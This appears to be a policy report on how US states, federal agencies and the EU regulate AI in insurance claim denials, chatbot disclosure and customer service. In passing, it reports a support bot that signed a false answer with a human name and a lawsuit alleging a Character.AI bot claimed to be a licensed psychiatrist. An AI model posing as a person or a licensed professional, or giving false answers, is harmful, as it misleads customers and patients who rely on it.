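The Trump administration wants to override many of the state AI laws that remain. Its *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed in December, argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and threatens to withhold some broadband money from states that have them.

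The order cancels no state law, and its effects have been limited. By late July 2026 the task force had acted in only one case, joining a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's broad AI law. A court paused enforcement, and the state then rewrote the law. The Commerce Department had not published its list, due in March. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

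The McCarran-Ferguson Act, which State Farm invoked in the Huskey case, gives state insurance regulation unusual protection, because only a federal law that "specifically relates to the business of insurance" can override it. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, NAIC argued that the Act would preserve state insurance rules, but warned of legal uncertainty until courts settled the point. Congress dropped the ban, but it could still override the state rules with a law that expressly names insurance.

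The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the framework called for preempting state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." KFF notes that the framework did not mention claims review and would let states keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to consumers. Whether a law like SB 1120 counts as a burden or as ordinary consumer protection would depend on the wording Congress chose.

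The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is much narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve state rules for companies that use AI, which would protect most laws on insurers. The distinction is less clear when one company both develops and uses a tool. naviHealth developed nH Predict and uses it to manage care, so it might argue that a state audit of the tool regulates it as a developer.

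In November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely. For now, ERISA leaves far more patients without the protection of state AI laws than any of the administration's actions has.

### Automated decisions in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to every kind of insurance. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as the refusal of a large claim normally would. An insurer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it, or if the customer explicitly consents. If the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the customer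 has the right to explain their side, contest the result and have a person step in. To automate these decisions using health data, the insurer generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The word "solely" could create the same loophole as in the United States, but the EU's Court of Justice has narrowed it. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the court ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in refusing a loan. By the same reasoning, a fraud score or a predicted length of stay could count as a decision when an insurer's staff almost always follow it, even if an employee signs off on the result.

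In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of how a system used their data to reach its result. A company that claims a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh that claim against the person's right. National data-protection authorities enforce these rules. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not explain why its software had rejected a customer's credit card application.

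The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. Its list of these systems includes software for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance, but not in home or motor insurance. Claims handling isn't listed either, so a private insurer's tool for refusing claims appears to fall outside these duties unless it also assesses risk or sets prices for life or health cover. The list does include systems that public authorities, or companies acting for them, use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, including healthcare.

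Under this distinction, a German who buys private health insurance could ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in setting the premium, but would have to rely on the GDPR if software refused to cover a hospital bill. The difference has little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for the systems on this list from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Disclosing a chatbot and reaching a person

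Rules for customer support mostly require companies to tell customers when they are talking to software. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that users know this, unless it is obvious. Cursor's support bot signed its false answer "Sam", which would probably break that rule in Europe today. Disclosure would have given the customer more reason to doubt the answer, but it wouldn't have made a correct one easier to get.

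In the United States, 11 states enacted 12 chatbot laws between January and late July 2026, according to Manatt Health. Most require disclosure, but they deal mainly with children, companion bots and users in a mental health crisis, so they do little for a bank customer stuck in automated menus.

Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 gives customers a stronger right to ask for a person. It bars large companies, and suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecoms, from relying only on automated systems for customer service. Companies must normally answer 95% of calls within three minutes. The law gave companies a year to adapt, so its first real test will come in 2027. A company could meet the time limit and still fail its customers if the employees who answer can't change a decision.

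EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, in force since June 2026, let a customer using an online tool such as a chatbot ask to deal with a person before signing a contract. After signing, the customer has that right only "in justified cases." A disputed insurance claim might qualify, but the wording is unclear. The European Commission has also considered a general right to human contact in its work on a Digital Fairness Act.

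The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would require companies to tell callers when they use AI and, on request, to transfer them to a person in the United States. The transfer rule combines access to a person with a requirement about where that person works, which may not matter to a customer who needs a refund. On an insurer's support line, requiring that the person be able to open an appeal would help callers more than requiring a US location.

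Some state legislators have proposed rules on who is liable when AI makes a mistake. An Illinois bill would stop companies from disclaiming liability when a chatbot's wrong or misleading information costs someone money, which would put the result of the Moffatt case into law. A California bill would prevent AI companies and their customers from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the software. Manatt Health found that no state had enacted a bill on liability for AI by late July.

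### Enforcement so far

The strongest American enforcement case on automated denials is the Labor Department's settlement with UMR, which relied on ERISA's general rules rather than an AI law. State attorneys general can also enforce laws that aren't specific to AI. In 2024, Massachusetts's attorney general advised companies that existing consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws apply to AI.

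In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the makers of Character.AI for practicing medicine without a license, alleging that one of the company's bots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The state hopes to stop the practice without having to prove that it injured a patient. No court had ruled against the company by late July.

There is little public evidence yet of penalties under the new insurance laws, and many of those laws are too recent to have produced any. Of the seven states that RISE Health counts for 2026, only Washington, Iowa and Alabama had laws in force by early December. Regulators also tend to fix problems privately during examinations, so a lack of published fines doesn't prove that insurers comply.

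### The industry's objections

Insurers and their advisers complain most about inconsistency. RISE Health describes a growing patchwork in which each state has its own disclosure formats, audit requirements and reporting dates. A national insurer may not be able to comply by adopting the strictest version everywhere, because the laws also differ in what they regulate. A program that recommends denials to a doctor may be lawful in Iowa and unlawful in Texas. A common federal standard would solve this, and could extend protection to self-funded plans if Congress wrote it as a minimum.

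The cost of human review is easier to estimate. Suppose an insurer receives a million requests a year and denies 100,000. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each denial at $150 an hour, the reviews cost $2.5 million, or $2.50 per request received. That is small compared with the $40 to $50 that PHTI estimates insurers already spend on each submission. It would be much harder to justify for a program like PxDx, which denies bills so small that ordinary review costs more than it saves. For those claims, a strict rule might lead an insurer to pay without review, which would raise spending but spare patients some wrongful denials.

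Another objection is that the rules will slow approvals. Most of the laws restrict only denials, and some openly encourage automation elsewhere. Iowa allows AI in the first review of a request, and Georgia's law expressly authorizes software to automate tasks, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). But California's duties on data, audits and periodic review also apply to tools that approve requests. A small insurer might decide that an approval tool isn't worth the paperwork, and its members would wait longer for an answer. Mello and colleagues accept that thorough human review before a denial may reduce the time AI saves, but consider that review necessary.

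### How to measure the laws' effects

No published study seems to have measured whether these laws reduce wrongful denials. Researchers could use the gap in ERISA to study their effect, because the same insurer often handles both state-regulated and self-funded plans in one state. Suppose an Iowa insurer's denial rate fell from 12% to 9% in its state-regulated plans after July 2026, and from 12% to 11% in the self-funded plans it runs. If nothing else had affected the two groups differently, the law would account for about two percentage points of the drop in the state-regulated plans.

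The true effect could be larger, since an insurer may change its procedures for everyone rather than run two systems. Researchers could check this against insurers in neighboring states without such a law. They would also need independent doctors to review random samples of denials from before and after the change. A falling denial rate could mean the insurer had stopped refusing care it owed, or that its doctors were approving weak requests to avoid extra work.
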